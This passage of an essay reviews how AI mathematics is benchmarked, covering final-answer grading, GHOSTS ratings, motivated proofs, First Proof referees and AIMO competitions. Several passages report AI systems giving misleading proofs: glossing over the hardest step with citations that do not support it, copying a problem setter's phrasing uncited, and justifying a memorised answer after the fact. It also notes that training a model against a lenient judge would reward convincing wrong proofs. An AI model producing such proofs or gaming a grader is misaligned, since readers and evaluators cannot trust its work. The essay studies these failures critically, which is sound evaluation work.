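The evidence suggests that scores had not run ahead of what models could do outside the test, although Goodhart's law would also lead one to expect that. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.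 It therefore made headway on about one in eleven, with very little human guidance.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the AI systems were not mainly resolving conjectures that a single counterexample could refute.

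The rise in Tier 4 scores thus came with a real gain in ability, though nobody can say how closely the scores tracked it. The same events make the complaint about saturation look stronger for MATH. A 2024 model that could not do research mathematics already scored 91% on it, which left nine points to reflect everything models learned between then and the October manuscripts.

Epoch AI has responded with tests made of unsolved problems. Its *About FrontierMath* presents a set called Open Problems, which mathematicians have sorted by how significant a solution would be. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes another set, of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The problems are stated in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check the proof. No solution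 can have leaked when the test begins, and models could saturate it only by settling the 68 problems.

These sets address the complaint about difficulty better than the one about range. Many of Erdős's problems are like olympiad problems, easy to state and hard to solve, but they are much harder. In its commentary on Open Problems, Epoch AI also acknowledges that finding constructions for well-defined questions "is only a part" of research. The test still doesn't cover choosing the question or the right definitions.

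In the 2024 paper, Frieder and colleagues wrote that fully automated systems, which would produce theorems and theories after someone had merely pointed them at a result, were "currently out of reach". That was fair in December 2024, but the 2026 results show that it no longer holds for theorems, since a single prompt containing an open problem is very close to what they had in mind. It is much less clear whether any system can build a worthwhile theory by itself.

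They also thought such systems unlikely to come into existence "without the proper datasets". Nobody outside the laboratories can check this, because the companies do not publish their training data and may have collected records of mathematical work privately. But the results do show that the field did not first have to build such datasets in public. The team had allowed for this in its conclusion, writing that time would tell whether proofs annotated by humans were necessary.

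## Final-answer grading: what a correct answer leaves out

A benchmark that grades only final answers can mislead even if its problems are new and hard enough to separate the best models.

To simplify 16/64, a pupil might cross out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom and get 1/4. The answer is correct, but the method is nonsense. It also gives 1/4 for 12/24, where the correct answer is 1/2. The pupil would get full marks on a test that included only the first fraction.

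Olympiad problems can have the same weakness. In Problem 1 of the 2024 IMO, contestants must find every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where the brackets mean rounding down. A solver can guess the answer, the even integers, after trying a few values. Nearly all the work is in proving that no other number qualifies. In Rute's forum thread about the second AIMO competition, one commenter described an OpenAI model's solution that reached the right answer but skipped cases the proof needed.

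A right-or-wrong mark also doesn't show how close a failed solution came or where it went wrong. Olympiad markers give up to 7 points per problem, and partial credit can decide a medal. One British contestant in 2026 solved four problems completely and got one point on another, for a total of 29 out of 42. That was exactly the gold medal boundary, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad (2026).

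Many mathematical tasks have no final answer to check. If a student has to prove that every weakly convergent sequence in a Banach space is bounded, the proof gives them nothing to put in the box that MATH requires. FrontierMath is far harder than MATH, but its main tiers also require short answers that a program can verify. Benchmarks of this kind leave out most of the proofs in a mathematics degree.

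### What GHOSTS recorded

Frieder's first attempt to mark more than the answer was GHOSTS, the dataset that Frieder and colleagues built for *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*. Its 709 prompts fall into six groups. They include exercises from graduate textbooks, proofs with a step removed, olympiad problems, and questions that treat the model as a search engine for definitions. The mathematicians on the team gave 1,636 ratings, which took several hundred hours of work, on this scale:

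| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed the question | A reply about differential equations to a question in number theory |
| 2 | Understood the question, entirely wrong | "The prime divisors of 111 are 8 and 6" |
| 3 | Partly correct | "The prime divisors of 111 are 3 and 6" |
| 4 | Mostly correct | "The prime divisors of 222 are 3 and 37" (2 is missing) |
| 5 | Completely correct | "The prime divisors of 111 are 3 and 37" |

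A rating of 2, 3 or 4 required at least one error code, for faults such as a missing step, an overlooked special case or a circular argument. There were ten error codes, plus five warning codes for replies that rambled, changed the notation or were otherwise awkward.

One prompt asked ChatGPT to prove that if two sets A and B are compact (in the plane, this means closed and bounded), then so is A + B, the set of all sums of a point in A and a point in B. ChatGPT replied that the statement was false. It gave a horizontal and a vertical line segment as a counterexample, but their sum is a solid square, which is compact. The rater gave this answer a 2, with codes for many wrong statements, a missing proof step and an unsupported inference. That score and its codes would be more useful than a zero to someone trying to improve the model.

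The two versions of ChatGPT from January 2023 averaged 3.20 and 3.29, below the team's pass mark of 3.5. GPT-4 averaged 4.15, though only on a subset of 170 prompts, and it still failed on the olympiad problems and on one chapter of a functional analysis textbook. All three models are long out of date, so these averages are only of historical interest.

The error codes remain more useful. On problems from MATH, the earlier ChatGPT version often reasoned correctly but then made a calculation error, so final-answer grading would have given it no credit for its reasoning. The team also rewrote about a fifth of the olympiad prompts, for instance by telling the model to work step by step. The model then made fewer false statements and calculation errors but more errors of logic. Its average rating barely rose, so someone who saw only that rating would have concluded that the rewording had almost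 no effect.

### Annotated proofs and motivated proofs

Few groups can spend hundreds of hours of mathematicians' time on every new model. Frieder's IMO Small Challenge was an attempt to automate part of the grading. It has 100 combinatorics problems, with proofs that people annotated in detail so that a language model, combined with an exact matching program, could check whether a submitted proof contained what it needed. Frieder and colleagues present the method as able to exclude wrong proofs but not to certify right ones. Any scheme of this kind may also fail to recognize a valid proof that takes an unexpected route, and they acknowledge that the variety of possible proofs makes automatic grading difficult.

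Their other proposal, the motivated proof, sets a higher standard than correctness. The paper's main example is Cantor's theorem, which holds that if a function f assigns to each element of a set X some subset of X, it always misses at least one subset. The usual textbook proof is very short:

> Let S be the set of all x in X that do not belong to f(x). Suppose S = f(y) for some y. Then y belongs to S exactly when y does not belong to f(y). Since f(y) = S, this is a contradiction, so S is not in the range of f.

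Every step is correct, but the reader has no idea where S came from. A motivated version would go more like this:

> We need a subset S that differs from f(y) for every y. Two sets differ if some element belongs to one and not the other. For a given y, the only element we know anything about is y itself, so we try to make y that element. Then y must belong to S exactly when it does not belong to f(y), which defines S.

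Take X = {1, 2, 3}, with f(1) = {1, 2}, f(2) = {3} and f(3) = {1, 3}. Only 2 is missing from its own subset, so S = {2}, and f never takes that value.

The team asked two models of the time, OpenAI's o1-preview and Meta's Llama 3.2, for motivated proofs of five results. For Cantor's theorem, Llama's proof included the contradictory claims that x belongs to its subset and that it doesn't, but then defined the set S correctly. As with the 16/64 trick, the reasoning was invalid but the answer was right, so a grader who checked only the definition of S would have passed it. The team thinks the proof was in Llama's training data and that the model produced the reasoning afterwards to justify it.

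They also hoped that requiring motivated proofs would make brute-force search less useful and favour models that generalise to new problems. They call the hope about generalisation speculative, and five results are far too few to test it.

### How far proofs lagged behind answers

In 2025, models were much better at getting final answers than at writing proofs. Within hours of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), Ivo Petrov and colleagues had experts mark models' solutions to its six proof problems, which were unpublished before the contest. In *Proof or Bluff?* they report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got about a quarter of the points and every other model they tried got less than 5%. Some of these models were doing well at the time on AIME, where each answer is a whole number.

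That July, MathArena tested publicly available models on the 2025 IMO, and the best scored below 40%, short of a bronze medal. In the same week, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores with models that the public could not yet use. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) explains that the olympiad certified only Google's result, because OpenAI had not entered and had arranged its own evaluation.

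According to *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), it was an open question in mid-2025 how closely final-answer accuracy tracks correct proofs. The paper collected more than 5,000 model-written proofs with human marks to study this. The question soon mattered less for olympiad problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored near 95% on the 2026 USAMO in MathArena's results, and two Chinese models got full marks at the IMO that July. Models went from mostly failing to write proofs at this level to perfect scores in about sixteen months.

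The next tests used research problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the First Proof round before the October one. That earlier round used ten unpublished problems with human proofs of at most eight pages. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with 24 hours for the whole set and no human help. At least two experts marked each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

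Together, the systems produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems. Nature reported that the best system, from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six. No system made progress on one problem, in metric geometry. By October, the same team's system could solve nine of a different set of ten problems.

The referees' comments are more relevant to Frieder's argument than the totals are, because they describe features of the solutions that a check of the final answer would have missed. The referees repeatedly noticed that the AI solutions worked through the routine parts in great detail but glossed over the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Several solutions to one problem borrowed phrasing, and even labels, from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set it, without citing that paper.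 Abouzaid and colleagues write that they would have called this plagiarism if a human had done it. One system also impressed the referees by solving a problem on stochastic differential equations with a new method.

### Who marks the proofs?

First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 solutions. Lauren Williams, one of its organisers, calls marking AI proofs "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof's earlier problems in February, and acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

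In 2024 Frieder and colleagues thought models were not yet good enough at mathematics to do the marking, which would be the obvious solution. Their small experiment showed one way model marking can go wrong. They gave Llama proofs from other prompts that had failed to produce motivated ones, and asked whether these proofs were motivated. Llama accepted them in 12 of 15 tries, probably because they were long and chatty, as motivated proofs tend to be. o1-preview accepted only 2 of 15. Llama did better when it had to pick the motivated proof out of a pair.

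QEDBench, a 2026 test of models as proof graders, found similar leniency about correctness. One model judge passed 90.2% of the solutions, while human experts passed 67.7%. Since the judge failed only 9.8% of the solutions and the experts failed 32.3%, the judge caught at most about 30% of the solutions the experts failed. Other judges may well be stricter, but a developer who relied on this one would badly overestimate a model, and a developer who trained a model to get passing grades from it would be teaching the model to write convincing wrong proofs.

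So the team's doubts about graders have held up better than the doubts many people had in 2024 about whether models could write proofs at all. I don't expect this to be permanent, since the grader and the prover are often the same kind of model.

 

Proof assistants such as Lean avoid the problem because they accept a proof only if every step follows. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* calls formal proofs "uniquely trustworthy" for this reason. It reports that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, although such systems needed the questions in a special form and took days. Somebody must still check that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

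Frieder and colleagues support this approach but have reservations about it as a test. Proof assistants come with tools that fill in small steps automatically, so a high score may partly reflect skill at using the tools. They cite research in which models did much worse without the common tools. When a formal proof fails, the error message resembles one from a programming language and doesn't explain what was wrong with the mathematical idea, so the complaint about right-or-wrong marks still applies.

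### The case for final answers

By comparison, final answers are easy to grade objectively. More than 4,000 teams entered the third AIMO competition, which had 50 final problems, so there could be 200,000 answers to mark. A program can mark them almost instantly.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who advises AIMO, defended final-answer grading in Rute's thread in October 2024. He would happily give no points for a bare answer to a question that asks for a proof, especially if the answer is a small number or just "true". But he argued that even the answers to AIMO's problems are meant to be hard to find, so finding one "is worth something".

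This depends on the design of each problem, and another commenter, Alex Meiburg, soon found a weak one among the ten published samples. In that problem, three airlines fly from an island, one every 100 days, one every 120 and one every 150. The task is to find the largest d for which there must be d consecutive days without a flight, whatever the timetables. The answer is 79. Meiburg pointed out that a program could try all 100 × 120 ways of shifting two of the timetables against the third. The pattern repeats every 600 days, so this takes about 7 million steps, and Terence Tao agreed that it was feasible. The program would find 79 without showing why it is the answer. Meiburg thought most of the other problems required some mathematical insight before a program could help.

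Guessing is a separate worry. Between them, the teams in the second competition gave the right answer to 47 of the 50 problems, far more than the 34 of the winning team. Frieder warned that some of these answers may have been guesses. Buzzard believed that the answers ran from 0 to 999, and the published samples fit that range. If 2,000 teams each guessed at random, the chance that at least one hit the answer to a given problem would be

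1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86.

On ten problems that no team could solve, the teams would therefore be expected to get eight or nine right between them. This assumes independent random guesses, but many teams ran the same few open models, which tend to repeat the same mistakes, and that lowers the chance that at least one team guesses correctly. Small answers raise it, since the answer to one sample problem is 3, a much likelier guess than 751. The 47 is best read as an upper limit on the number of problems the teams had solved.

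Lucky guesses hardly affect the winner's score, because a team that guessed at random on all 50 problems would score 0.05 points on average. The third competition also allowed answers up to 99,999, which cuts the chance that at least one of 2,000 random guesses is correct to about 2%. Frieder's competitions are thus fairly well protected against luck, but they still give credit for a correct answer reached by a bad argument.

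### AIMO's first steps beyond the answer

In June 2026 AIMO launched a competition with six IMO-style problems, in which experts grade the proofs (AIMO Prize, 2026). Entrants may build only on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus model families, whose developers publish both the models and their training data, so outsiders can check the data for leaked problems. No results appear to have been published yet. With only six problems, the experts' comments will probably be more informative than the ranking.

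In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which Frieder advises, Štefánik and colleagues make the same complaint, that a correct final answer does not show whether the reasoning behind it was sound. They ask entrants to predict which of the problems a model answered correctly will still be answered correctly when the numbers or wording change, instead of having anyone read the reasoning.

This seems difficult. The organisers tried two simple methods on a small model from DeepSeek. One used the model's internal state and was right up to 58% of the time, and the other used signs of the model's confidence and reached 69%. Random guessing would get 50%, so with margins of 7.5 and 10 points, the weaker method may be no better than chance. Submissions closed on October 25, and the organisers have scheduled a workshop for December 11, 2026.

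The challenge still uses final answers to decide which models are robust. A model that cancels digits would fail if 16/64 were changed to 12/24, and the organisers want to catch that kind of failure. But a model that solved the airline problem by trying every timetable would still get the right answer however the numbers changed, so it would count as robust without having given a proof.
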